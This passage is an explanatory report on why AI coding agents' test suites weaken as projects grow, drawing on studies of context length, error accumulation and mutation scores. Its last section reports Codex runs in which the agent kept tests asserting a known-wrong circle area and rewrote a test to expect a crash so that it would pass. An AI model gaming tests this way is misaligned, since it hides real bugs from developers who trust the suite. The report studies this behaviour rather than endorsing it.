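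Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, isolated length more cleanly, but they lengthened the prompt, not the program. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that ask a model to write a function from a description, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of padding between the description and the final instruction. For the two small open models in the table, they also masked the padding so the models couldn't read it, and the only remaining change was the distance between the description and the instruction. For the two larger models, they used blank space as padding.

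| Model | Padding | No padding | 7,500 tokens | 15,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | masked | 57.3% | 35.3% | 40.8% | 7.3% |
| Mistral 7B | masked | 34.8% | 26.3% | 24.4% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | blank | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 | blank | 86.0% | 75.0% | 83.5% | 84.2% |

Extra length clearly hurt the small models, but GPT-4o lost only 3.1 points at 30,000 tokens and Gemini 2.0 lost 1.8. Claude's published results for HumanEval are identical to its results for an unrelated arithmetic task, so at least one set is probably a copying error. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Du and colleagues link the decline to how models learn to handle position in a text during training, and developers can change how models learn this.

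Distance of this kind is unlikely to explain why coverage is lower for larger functions in single model calls. A 35-line function, the median length in Shi and colleagues' complex set, is only a few hundred tokens long, far less than the padding in these experiments. Distance is a more realistic concern for a coding agent that reads tens of thousands of tokens of project code, although that code is also much harder to ignore than blank space.

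## Why does larger code need so many more tests?

Part of the decline comes from the programs themselves and would affect human testers too. A longer program has more behaviour to check, and the amount can grow much faster than the number of lines. Three short calculations illustrate this growth, although each relies on an assumption that is often false for real programs.

### Independent decisions

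The price function from the first section has three independent "if" statements and therefore eight paths. With k independent decisions, the number is

$$\text{paths} = 2^k$$

Ten decisions give 1,024 paths, and twenty give 1,048,576.

Full branch coverage doesn't require testing every path. Bang, Aydin and Bultan (2015) point out in *Automatically Computing Path Complexity of Programs* that cyclomatic complexity is an upper limit on the number of tests it requires, and that this limit rises by only one with each extra "if". Twenty "if" statements in a row therefore need at most 21 tests, and just two if the conditions are independent, but those two tests follow only two of more than a million paths. As a function grows, full branch coverage remains achievable but becomes weaker evidence that the decisions work in combination.

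Some real code has all 2^k paths. *Speeding Up SMT-Based Quantitative Program Analysis* (2014) gives the example of modular exponentiation, a calculation common in encryption. The program makes one decision for each binary digit of the exponent, and every combination of decisions can occur, so a 32-bit exponent gives about 4.3 billion paths.

More often the formula gives too many or too few paths. The rangeCheck method in Java's standard library has three "if" statements in a row but only four paths, because it stops with an error as soon as one of the conditions holds. Other paths are impossible because their conditions contradict each other. In an example from *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016), one condition requires a number to be zero or less and a later one requires the same number to be above 1. *Computing Maximum Fixed Point Solutions over Feasible Paths in Data Flow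 Analyses* (2022) reviews earlier research that found that between 9% and 40% of conditional statements have a detectable link to impossible paths, and that a path with more conditions is more likely to be impossible.

Loops have the opposite effect, since every extra repetition creates new paths. Java's binary search method has a cyclomatic complexity of 4, the same as rangeCheck, but Bang and colleagues calculate that the number of paths through binary search grows exponentially with the number of steps the program may take.

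### Nested conditions

A line inside several nested "if" statements runs only if every one of the conditions holds. Suppose that a test meets each condition with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of reaching a line behind d conditions is then

$$P(\text{reach}) = p^d$$

*Estimating software testing complexity* (Ferrer, Chicano and Alba, 2013) multiplies probabilities in much the same way to predict how hard a program is to test automatically. It uses 0.5 for comparisons such as "a is less than b". The table gives the results for that value and for a higher one, 0.8, with the number of independent tests needed for a 95% chance of reaching the line at least once.

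| Nested conditions | Chance at 0.8 each | Tests for 95% | Chance at 0.5 each | Tests for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2 | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | 51% | 5 | 12.5% | 23 |
| 8 | 17% | 17 | 0.4% | 766 |

Cyclomatic complexity doesn't capture this difficulty. Eight "if" statements have a complexity of 9 whether they are in sequence or nested, a weakness that Ferrer and colleagues also mention. Two tests can cover every branch of eight independent statements in sequence, even though there are 256 paths through them. Nested statements have only nine paths, but covering every branch takes nine tests, one that satisfies all eight conditions and eight that each fail at a different level.

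It is unrealistic to assume that every condition holds with the same probability. *TESTEVAL* (2024), the paper that introduced the LeetCode benchmark from the second section, reports how often 100 random inputs per program reached each of 983 branches. At least 99% of the inputs reached 498 of the branches, but fewer than 40% reached 260 of them. One rare condition can therefore matter more than the depth of the nesting. Random tests get past five nested conditions 95% of the time if each condition holds 99% of the time, but a single condition that holds 1% of the time stops nearly all of them.

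Conditions also depend on each other. An order above 100 is also above 50, so the second check adds no difficulty. A language model that reads the code doesn't pick inputs at random, so p is better understood as its chance of working out a suitable value for one condition. A coding agent can also run the test, detect that the test missed the line and try again, so nesting should be less of an obstacle for agents than for single model calls.

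### Pairs of features

Many faults appear only when two features meet, as in the generated database that could join tables and group results but couldn't do both in one query. With n features, the number of pairs is

$$\text{pairs} = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

A program with ten features has 45 pairs of features, and one with 100 has 4,950, which is 110 times as many. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this kind of growth explains why the gap they found between visible and held-out tests widens with program size.

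As an estimate of the tests required, 4,950 is far too high. Most pairs of features in a large program have nothing to do with each other, and one test can exercise many pairs at once. For options that are simply on or off, *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) gives the exact minimum number of tests that try all four settings of every pair. It is the smallest N for which

$$n \leq \binom{N-1}{\lceil N/2 \rceil}$$

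Six tests are enough for up to ten options. Testing 100 options takes ten tests, because nine can handle at most 56 options and ten can handle up to 126. The price function needs four tests. One of them must be a non-bulk order from a member, which would expose the swapped discounts that the all-true and all-false orders missed.

According to the US standards institute NIST, the number of tests this method needs grows only logarithmically with the number of parameters, but exponentially with how many of them the tester wants to combine. But NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that, in studies between 1999 and 2004, one or two parameters caused most software failures. An example with two is a fault that appears only when the altitude is 0 and the volume is below 2.2. Failures that needed three or more were progressively rarer, and NIST has never seen one that needed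 more than six.

Most software needs more than ten tests for 100 options, though. Some features, such as sorting in ascending and in descending order, can't appear in the same test. More importantly, a test that switches on 50 options needs an oracle for their combined result, which is much harder to work out than the result for one or two options. Testers therefore write many small tests as well.

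The number of those small tests should grow at least roughly in proportion to the code. Under Watson and McCabe's rule of at least V(G) tests per function, a project with ten times as many similar functions needs ten times as many tests, even if the tester ignores interactions between functions.

### How many tests do agents write?

Agents' test suites don't grow even in proportion to the code. The table gives the average test suite size in the 240-project experiment by Pasternak and colleagues.

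| Tests written by | Tests, small projects | Medium | Large | Lines of test code, small projects | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 37 | 162 | 752 | 299 | 1,312 | 3,522 |
| Claude Code | 152 | 309 | 503 | 1,091 | 2,242 | 4,110 |
| Cursor | 124 | 167 | 210 | 933 | 1,638 | 2,442 |
| Codex | 32 | 54 | 58 | 317 | 594 | 777 |

Small projects have at most 1,000 lines and large ones at least 5,000, so the large projects are at least five times as long. Claude Code wrote 3.3 times as many tests for the large projects as for the small ones, Codex 1.8 times and Cursor 1.7 times. Codex averaged at most 31 lines of code per test on small projects and at least 86 on large ones. Lines of test code, assertions and output tokens increased more than the number of tests, but none increased fivefold for any agent. The largest increase was in Claude Code's output tokens, which grew 4.2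 times.

The human suites have 20 times as many tests for large projects as for small ones, which seems to be the opposite pattern, but this figure is unreliable because a few enormous suites dominate the averages. The human suites average 679 tests for Python projects, compared with 49 for C++ and 60 for Rust. In the large projects, the agents wrote an average of 495 fewer tests than the humans, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1,504 fewer to 514 more, so it is unclear which group wrote more.

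The number of tests is a partly misleading measure. The human Python suites have about three lines of test code and half an assertion per test, probably because some developers wrote one short test and ran it on many inputs, each of which counted as a separate test. Lines of test code are less affected by this. Measured in lines, the human suites grew about twelvefold from small to large projects, while the agents' suites grew between 2.5 and 3.8 times.

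These growth rates match the changes in mutation score reasonably well. Among the three agents, Claude Code's test code grew the most, and its score fell the least, by 11 points. Cursor's and Codex's test code grew by similar, smaller factors, and their scores fell by 21 and 29 points. The human suites grew more than any agent's, and their score fell by about as much as Claude Code's. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there are only four kinds of author and they differ in many other ways.

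A larger test suite isn't always stronger, either. On large projects, the human-written suites contain 44% more lines than Cursor's but catch fewer mutants.

TestSuiteBench, where agents write tests from a specification alone, allows a more direct comparison because every application comes with a reference suite that catches all the mutants. Egashira and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contain, while Claude Opus 5 wrote only 9% fewer. Across the models, mutation scores tended to be higher when the agent wrote more tests and when the application needed fewer.

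More thorough testing also costs more. The higher reasoning effort that improved Sol's mutation score also raised its cost per application from $0.45 to $2.40. Opus 5 cost $10.56 per application.

The number of tests can't be the whole explanation, because Opus wrote nearly as many as the reference suites contain and still missed 44.5% of the mutants. Combining the suites from Opus, Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash raised the share of mutants caught to only 59%, from 54% for Opus alone. The other 41%, almost 5,000 mutants, survived all three suites. More tests of the same kind would probably miss many of these too.

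### Missing combinations of inputs

Egashira and colleagues report that agents commonly test the core functions but leave out edge cases and combinations of inputs. In their main example, a mutant of the code-search tool ast-grep ignores every file after the first.

With a single file, as in Sol's test, the mutant and the correct program produce the same output, so no assertion could tell them apart. Coverage probably wouldn't reveal the gap either, because if the program handles its files in a loop, one file is enough to run every line of it.

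Opus's test used two files, but the second file also has to contain a match, and the test has to check for it. The tester has to think of this combination in advance, because nothing in a single-file result suggests that anything is missing.

Another ast-grep mutant survived both suites. It misses "await" expressions (which make a program wait for a result) in JavaScript code, but only when the user names no file and the tool searches the current folder. Opus tested "await" in Python and tested JavaScript with a different pattern, naming the file both times. Sol never tested "await". A test catches this mutant only if it combines JavaScript, "await" and no file name. A suite that covers every pair of these conditions could still miss it, because each pair might appear in a different test.

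Some surviving mutants can be caught without a combination. In cmatrix, a program that fills the screen with falling characters, one mutant crashes whenever the user asks for all characters in bold. Sol missed this mutant because it tried only the option for occasional bold. In a fourth example, Opus chose the right input but checked the output too loosely. The researchers don't report how many of the thousands of surviving mutants fall into each category.

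The same weakness can appear inside a single line of code. *NEUROTESTGEN* (2026) examines the methods that its test generator did not fully cover. In one, a decision depended on several conditions, and the language model did not vary which ones were true. Three conditions have eight combinations of true and false, though ordinary branch coverage requires only that the whole decision be true at least once and false at least once.

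Unclear specifications don't seem to explain much of the weakness in Sol's tests. A model that doesn't know what the program should do with two files may avoid testing that case, but Sol's mutation score rose by less than half a point when Egashira and colleagues also gave it the finished program to run.

Sol could look up the right answer for any input it thought of, so its main difficulty was choosing which inputs to test. The researchers ran this check only on Sol, so it doesn't show what holds back Opus, which writes about four and a half times as many tests relative to the reference suites.

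## Do models make more mistakes when they read and write more code at once?

Human testers also need more tests for larger programs, but language models may also become less reliable as the text they work with grows. Even if they don't, a longer program gives them more chances to make a mistake. Long text clearly hurts small models but seems to harm strong ones much less. Accumulating mistakes explain the failures of large programs better than long text does, although the usual formula for them is too simple. Most of the experiments used artificial tasks and small or older models, and none tested the strongest models of late 2026.

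### How attention spreads over a longer text

Before a language model produces each new token, it weighs the earlier ones with a mechanism called attention. Roughly speaking, it scores every earlier token for relevance and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here s is a token's score. A token with a larger share has more influence on the output. The shares have a fixed total, so each added token reduces the shares of the others. Suppose one important token scores 5 and all the others score 0. The important token's share is 60% in a text of 100 tokens, 13% in one of 1,000 and 1.5% in one of 10,000.

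A model can compensate by giving the relevant token a higher score relative to the others. In this example, a score of about 9.6 would keep its share at 60% in the longest text. Real models also repeat the calculation many times with different scores, and training can teach them to pick out a few tokens among thousands. Dilution is therefore a risk of the design, but not inevitable.

Tian and Zhang (2025), in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, found that five older coding models gave a smaller share of their attention to the user's instructions as they wrote more code. Some of this drop is arithmetic, since the instructions stay the same length while the code grows. If every token got an equal share of attention, 100 tokens of instructions would get half of it after 100 tokens of code and a tenth after 900. A falling share therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost track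 of the instructions.

Tian and Zhang also found that, among problems with the same difficulty rating, incorrect programs were longer than correct ones, by 42% on easy problems, 40% on medium ones and 96% on hard ones. They take this as a sign that writing more code causes errors, but there are other explanations. Each rating covers many different problems, and those with long solutions may be harder for other reasons. Confusion about a problem may also cause a model to write long, roundabout code. Correct programs were shorter on hard problems than on medium ones, probably because the models mainly solved the hard problems that have short solutions.

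Their experiment with strengthening the instructions is better evidence. At each step, they ran the model once with the instructions and once with the instructions masked, then exaggerated the difference:

$$\text{adjusted output} = \omega \times \text{output with instructions} + (1 - \omega) \times \text{output without}$$

A value of ω above 1 gives the instructions more influence. The best result was for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, which solved 88.5% of the HumanEval problems, up from 75.6%. However, the researchers applied the adjustment only after the model's first program had failed, so the model got a second attempt and could not lose a correct answer. A plain second attempt might have produced some of this gain. HumanEval's functions are also short, which leaves little room for dilution.

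### More text, same task

A more direct test is to pad the input while keeping the task the same. In the padding experiments described earlier, Du and colleagues found that padding lowered performance on coding problems a lot for small models and a little for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. The small models' losses didn't come mainly from failing to find the relevant text. With inputs padded to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

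Du and colleagues then had models copy out the relevant passage and solve the problem from the copy alone. At about 26,000 tokens, this raised Mistral 7B's score on a set of maths problems from 35.5% to 66.7%, so the padding had caused much of the loss. On a separate test with long documents, GPT-4o gained at most about 4 points.

The closest evidence on test writing comes from *CLOVER* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 845 problems from 12 Python repositories. Its prompts range from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The added text is code from the same repository, chosen by checking which files the original human-written test executes. In one task, the model must write a working test that uses a particular function or class. The table gives success rates by maximum prompt length for six of the 14 models.

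| Model | No added code | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.9% | 46.2% | 39.8% | 48.4% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o | 28.7% | 37.2% | 42.6% | 40.9% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.9% | 17.9% | 23.2% | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.9% | 14.9% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 18.3% |
| Codestral 22B | 20.0% | 28.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | not run |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 23.2% | 25.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | not run |

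The two strongest models did much better with added code, and there is no clear decline up to 64,000 tokens. The added code is useful, so its benefits may hide some harm from the extra length. But an agent that opens relevant files faces the same trade-off, so the combined effect is what matters in practice.

Five open-weight models, including the last two in the table, scored zero at 16,000 tokens. Xu and colleagues found gibberish in their output, such as stray line-break symbols and random words. Three of the five failed this way at half the length they officially support. Gradual dilution is unlikely to cause such a sudden collapse. One of the three was a 7B Mistral model, yet the 7B Mistral model that Du and colleagues tested still wrote some working code after 30,000 tokens of padding. The collapse may therefore come from particular model versions or from the way the researchers ran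 them.

In CLOVER's hardest task, a test has to run up to ten specified blocks of code. The task has two versions, with prompts averaging about 58,000 and 94,000 tokens. GPT-4o succeeded in 32.7% of cases with the shorter prompts and 31.8% with the longer ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 29.0% to 30.8%. The scores are low largely because the models often failed to write a working test. With the shorter prompts, only 42.1% of GPT-4o's tests ran and passed, and about three quarters of those covered every required block.

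Jain and colleagues also varied how much text models could see in TESTGENEVAL. When a model had to add one test to an existing suite, extra context helped up to about 32,000 tokens. When it had to write a whole suite, coverage barely rose even though it could see more of the file being tested, so being unable to see the code wasn't the main limit on coverage. GPT-4o's suites covered only 35.2% of lines on average. Jain and colleagues suggest that a model can write a plausible suite after seeing only part of a file, but must understand the existing tests to add to a suite.

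### The same steps inside a longer task

A longer task can also make its early steps less reliable. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (not the Zhao who led the SpecBench study), tested this with chains of simple arithmetic. The model starts from a number and applies a list of instructions, each of which multiplies the current number by one value and adds another:

$$x_k = a_k x_{k-1} + b_k$$

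Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, 100 chains of 24 steps and the same chains extended to 48 steps, running each version eight times. The first 24 steps were identical, but the model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one, a drop of 15.5 percentage points. Further experiments with new chains gave similar results. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger drop, of 31.5 percentage points, when Zhao extended its chains from 48 steps to 96.

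Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of instructions, even when the model only had to carry out the first half. The longer lists added 144 tokens, far fewer than the padding used by Du and colleagues. With gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the effect. Qwen3-8B also wrote 42% more text when the lists were longer, so it isn't clear whether it had trouble finding the right entry or keeping its longer reasoning in order.

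When Zhao presented steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value for step 24, Qwen3-8B's error rate returned to its short-task level. Splitting a long task can therefore help, but this split depended on someone supplying a correct intermediate result. These are small models doing artificial exercises, so the effect may be a different size in coding agents.

### A small chance of error on every line

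Now suppose that length doesn't affect the model at all. It gets each line of code right with probability p, independently of the other lines. A program of n lines has no errors only if every line is right:

$$P(\text{no errors}) = p \times p \times \dots \times p = p^n$$

| Chance that a line is right | 100 lines | 1,000 lines | 10,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
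| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each row moves the figures one column to the right, so cutting the error rate to a tenth allows a program ten times as long with the same chance of being correct. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the length at which the chance of success falls to a chosen level s:

$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

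If errors on different lines are independent, a model that gets each line right 99.9% of the time has a 50% chance of writing 693 lines without a mistake. At 99.99% per line, it has the same chance of writing 6,931 lines correctly. A small improvement in per-line accuracy can therefore make much longer tasks possible.

To measure how many steps models can manage, Sinha and colleagues gave them a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked them to add up the numbers for a long series of those words. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one answer and be right at least 80% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432. The formula implies that GPT-5 got about 99.99% of its steps right and Claude about 99.95%. DeepSeek-V3, which had to answer without writing out its reasoning, could add no more than six.

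The formula gives the chance of a perfect result, not the average quality of the work. A model that gets 99.9% of lines right averages one error per 1,000 lines, whatever the program's size. The formula can help explain why agents in *ProgramBench* never passed every test, or why a whole test suite passes much less often than a single test. It can't explain on its own why agents' tests catch a smaller share of mutants in large projects, because a constant error rate would leave that share unchanged. But even with a constant error rate, a larger program could pass a smaller share of its tests if each test runs more code.

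### Fixing mistakes and building on them

Real errors aren't independent, and an agent can go back and fix them. If it finds and fixes a share r of its errors, the chance of a correct program becomes

$$P(\text{no errors left}) = \bigl(1 - (1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

If a model gets 99.9% of lines right at first and then fixes 90% of its errors, a 1,000-line program has a 90% chance of being correct, compared with 37% without the fixes. A study by the research organization METR, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), compared failed runs from an early GPT-4 agent with failed runs from a later model. The later model was much better at adapting after a mistake, while the GPT-4 agent tended to repeat the same unsuccessful action.

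An agent can fix only the errors it notices, and its tests get weaker as projects grow. Suppose that Codex makes one error per 1,000 lines and fixes every error its tests catch. Suppose also that its tests miss its own errors as often as they missed mutants in the 240-project experiment, which was 16% of the time in small projects and 45% in large ones. Codex would then leave one error per 6,250 lines in small projects and about one per 2,200 in large ones, even though it makes errors at the same rate in both. This is only an illustration, because a model's own mistakes may be harder for its tests to catch than mutants are.

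Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns, adding one number at a time and answering without reasoning first. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested made an error within 15 turns more than half the time, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation continued.

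To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. When all the earlier answers were correct, the largest models were still almost perfect after 100 turns, so the length of the conversation hardly affected them. The more wrong answers were inserted, the more errors the models made. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue a text plausibly will continue a text full of errors with more errors.

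Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem, even when every previous answer was wrong. Their reasoning never referred back to those answers, which may be why. A coding agent can't ignore its earlier work so easily, because its mistakes are in the files it has to build on, as in *SlopCodeBench*.

Self-conditioning affects how bad a flawed program becomes and how hard it is to repair. It doesn't change the p^n calculation, because one error already rules out a perfect result.

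### Does the failure rate rise during a long task?

If every step carried the same risk of failure, the success rate would fall by the same proportion with each added step. Mittal (2026) tested nine mostly small or older models on four artificial tasks in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, this pattern fit the results better than a straight-line decline or a sudden drop.

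In one task, the agent must follow a hidden chain of links by inspecting one link at a time. DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded with two or four links, but only 67% of the time with eight and 27% with 16. If the risk of failure were the same at every link, a 67% success rate at eight links would imply about 82% at four and 45% at 16. The agent therefore did better than a constant risk would predict on short chains and worse on long ones. Each figure seems to come from only about 15 runs, although GPT-4o-mini showed a similar pattern.

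Mittal also tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of text length. In the other three tasks, agents with a shortened history declined faster than agents with the full history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the text. But shortening the history also removed the agents' own earlier work, which they may have needed. The result therefore doesn't show that extra text is harmless, though it is a good reason to be careful about trimming an agent's history.

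Most of the debate about realistic software tasks has been about METR's data, which measure a task's length by how long it takes a human. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time explains the data well. Each agent would have a half-life: if it succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks, it should succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. Ord took the pattern as a sign that tasks consist of many steps that all have to succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

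Ord also noted a complication. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of surviving each hour, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average success rate is

$$\frac{0.9 + 0.1}{2} = 50\% \text{ after one hour}, \qquad \frac{0.9^2 + 0.1^2}{2} = 41\% \text{ after two}$$

If every task had the same constant risk, the figure after two hours would be 25%. The failure rate seems to fall as the work goes on, even though it is constant within each task, because nearly all the long tasks that still succeed are easy ones.

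In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fitted a more flexible curve:

$$P(\text{success on a task of length } t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

λ sets the time scale. The failure rate stays constant during a task if k = 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. Predictions for very reliable performance remain uncertain, because this curve puts the task length for 99% success at a twentieth of what METR's own curve gives, and the data aren't enough to tell which is right.

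Zhao objects that a curve of this kind can't show what happens within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve when the failure rate within each task is constant, or even when it rises. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. In an analysis that Zhao cites, repeated runs in METR's data all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. An agent's success therefore seems to depend more on which task it gets than on random slips that could happen in any run.

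Zhao's own analysis of the repeated runs found no evidence that the failure rate falls as agents work, and for several leading models it pointed to a rise. But the analysis assumes that the early part of a long task is as easy as a short task, and Zhao's arithmetic experiment contradicted this assumption. It is therefore still unclear whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work. METR's data also provide little evidence about code length, since some short programs take people a long time to write.

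### Agents that read files in pieces

A coding agent usually opens one file or part of a file at a time, and even a whole 10,000-line project is only about 100,000 tokens, at roughly ten tokens per line. In CLOVER, the best models of 2024 handled prompts of nearly that length without a clear drop in performance, so prompt length is unlikely to be the main reason current agents do worse on large projects. It may matter more for smaller models, or in long sessions where old output accumulates.

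Accumulating mistakes fit the evidence better, at least when agents build programs. An agent that reads a program in pieces reads only a little code at a time, but it still has to rely on its conclusions about one file when it works on the next. If it misunderstands how one module stores its data, it may write several others that depend on the misunderstanding. The *SpecBench* database whose features didn't work together had this kind of fault.

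Neither cause explains much of the decline in agents' tests. In the 240-project experiment, almost all the tests were valid, so errors weren't accumulating in them. Claude Code took far more actions than Codex and wrote much longer test suites, which should have exposed it to more text and given it more chances for error, but its mutation score fell by much less. The weaker suites were missing necessary tests. An agent can leave out a test without making a mistake in the ones it writes, for example because it never opened the relevant file.

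## Why do agents leave parts of a large project untested or wrongly tested?

Coding agents usually stop once their tests pass, but passing tests can miss whole files or assert wrong results. Records of one agent's work show both problems. Experiments with short functions also show how a bug in a program can be carried into the tests meant to catch it. None of these studies measured whether the problems become more common as projects grow, so their link to project size is an inference.

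### What Codex did in 675 runs

To find out how agents end up with weak test suites, Pasternak and colleagues repeated their test-writing experiment using only Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent wrote tests three times for each of 225 projects, and the researchers examined its commands, reasoning and final tests.

| What the record shows | Runs | Share of all 675 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex left relevant source code unread or knowingly dropped something it should have tested | 103 | 15.3% |
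| Codex kept a test with a faulty oracle | 75 | 11.1% |
| Codex never tried to measure coverage | 376 | 55.7% |

A run can appear in more than one row. The top two rows count only runs where the researchers found evidence in the record, so the true rates may be higher.

In one run on minisketch, a C++ library, Codex read the public interface and the shared code, but none of the eight files that handle different storage sizes, from one byte to eight. Its tests used all eight sizes, so these files were partly tested. But an agent that hasn't read a file doesn't know what special cases it contains, and can test them only by luck.

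In one run on geometer, a Python geometry library, Codex didn't measure coverage. It ran its test suite four times, with 16 failures, then 3, then 1, then none, and stopped with 93 passing tests. The results showed which tests were failing, but not which parts of the program had no tests. The prompt never mentioned measuring coverage. When Codex did try to measure it in other runs, it often seems to have failed, since the records show an attempt in 211 runs but a successful measurement in only 99.

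It is harder to say how much these habits weaken the tests. The researchers write that the weakest runs share them, but don't report how common the habits are in the strongest runs. In the main experiment, Codex covered nearly all the lines of small projects anyway, so skipping the measurement may do little harm there. The best sign that the habits matter is that Codex's scores on 41 projects rose somewhat when the researchers gave it instructions designed to prevent these habits.

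Pasternak and colleagues don't break the three rates down by project size, but there are good reasons to expect more unread code in large projects. In the minisketch run, Codex's first reading command asked for up to 1,220 lines from four files. One such command could display an entire small project, but a large project would need at least five such commands. In the main experiment, Codex averaged 12 actions on small projects and 27 on large ones, so it took less than half as many actions per line of code on the large projects. Claude Code went from 29 actions to 136. Codex's line coverage was also much lower on large projects, as one would expect if it left more files unread.

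All the records come from one model in one tool, and that combination's performance fell the most as projects grew in the main experiment. Claude Code and Cursor may fail for other reasons.

In the records, Codex also recognized some of the projects, although the researchers had tried to disguise them. Before reading any code from PyJWT, a Python library for login tokens, it wrote that it could use its knowledge of the library's original tests. An agent that recognizes a library may read less of its code, but the researchers didn't examine whether this happened.

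### How a test copies the program's fault

In another run on geometer, Codex noticed that the program calculates the area of a circle as 2πr² instead of πr². Its final suite still asserts that a circle of radius 2 has an area of 8π, when the correct answer is 4π.

The task encouraged this, because the prompt required Codex to leave the program unchanged and finish with every test passing. A test that expected the correct area would have failed. Codex could have omitted the area from its tests, but that would have left that part of the program untested.

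In a run on pyflwdir, a library for river data, Codex first wrote a test that expected a clear error message when inputs are missing. The program has a check that should produce this message, but when Codex ran the test, the program got past the check and crashed later while trying to subtract one missing value from another. Codex had probably found a real bug. It then changed the test to expect the crash, so the test will fail if a developer fixes the check.

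In both cases, Codex had evidence that something was wrong. A model can also copy a fault without noticing it. Suppose that a programmer has swapped the two discounts in the price function from the first section, so that members get 20 off instead of 10, and a model writes a test for it:

1. The model reads the code and finds that it subtracts 20 for a member.
2. It chooses an input, such as an ordinary order from a member with a base price of 100.
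3. It needs an expected result, so it follows the code and gets 80.
4. It writes a test that asserts a price of 80. Under the shop's actual rules, the price should be 90.
5. The test passes, and the model moves on.

If the model does this for all eight combinations of member, bulk and express, the suite covers every line, branch and path. It also kills all six mutants, because each mutant changes at least one of the eight prices. Yet four of the eight assertions are wrong, and neither coverage nor mutation score shows this because both are measured against the existing program.

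A test that asserts a wrong price copied from faulty code catches mutants just as well as one that asserts the right price. Copied faults therefore can't explain why mutation scores fall on large projects. They are an additional weakness that the scores don't measure.

Copying expected results from the program does more harm when every test must pass, even if the model rarely does it. Suppose that ten tests reach a fault, nine with the correct expected result and one with a result copied from the program. The nine correct tests fail and the copied one passes. If the agent then deletes or edits tests until they all pass, any remaining tests that reach the fault will expect the wrong result.

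### Experiments with faulty programs

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, measured how much faulty code misleads a model that is writing tests. They used 470 short Python problems and 11 models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Each model wrote tests from a description of the task, from a correct or faulty program, or from both. The table averages the results over the study's three problem sets. A test is correct if it passes on the correct program, and only correct tests count towards catching the fault.

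| What the model was shown | Correct tests | Faulty programs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 72.4% | 69.0% |
| Description and correct program | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Description and faulty program | 47.1% | 63.3% |
| Correct program only | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Faulty program only | 47.0% | 42.1% |

Seeing a correct program helped the models choose better tests. Adding a faulty program to the description lowered the share of correct tests by 25 percentage points, but it lowered the share of faults caught by only about 6, because one correct test can be enough to catch a fault. Without a description, the models caught far fewer faults.

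Models also write wrong tests through mistakes of their own, not only by copying faulty code. When models saw only a faulty program, 34.8% of their tests passed on it, so at most that share copied its behaviour. 47.0% passed on the correct program, so at least 18% passed on neither.

Huang and colleagues looked for the same effect in real projects, where the average bug detection rate was 13.5% when models were given the repaired code and 7.1% when they were given the faulty code. These rates count only suites in which every test was correct. If any correct test counts, the gap narrows to 35.3% against 31.0%. The sample is also small, at 41 of 993 bugs. For most of the others, the models produced no correct tests, which the researchers attribute mainly to the length of the code. The study therefore provides little evidence about copying in long programs.

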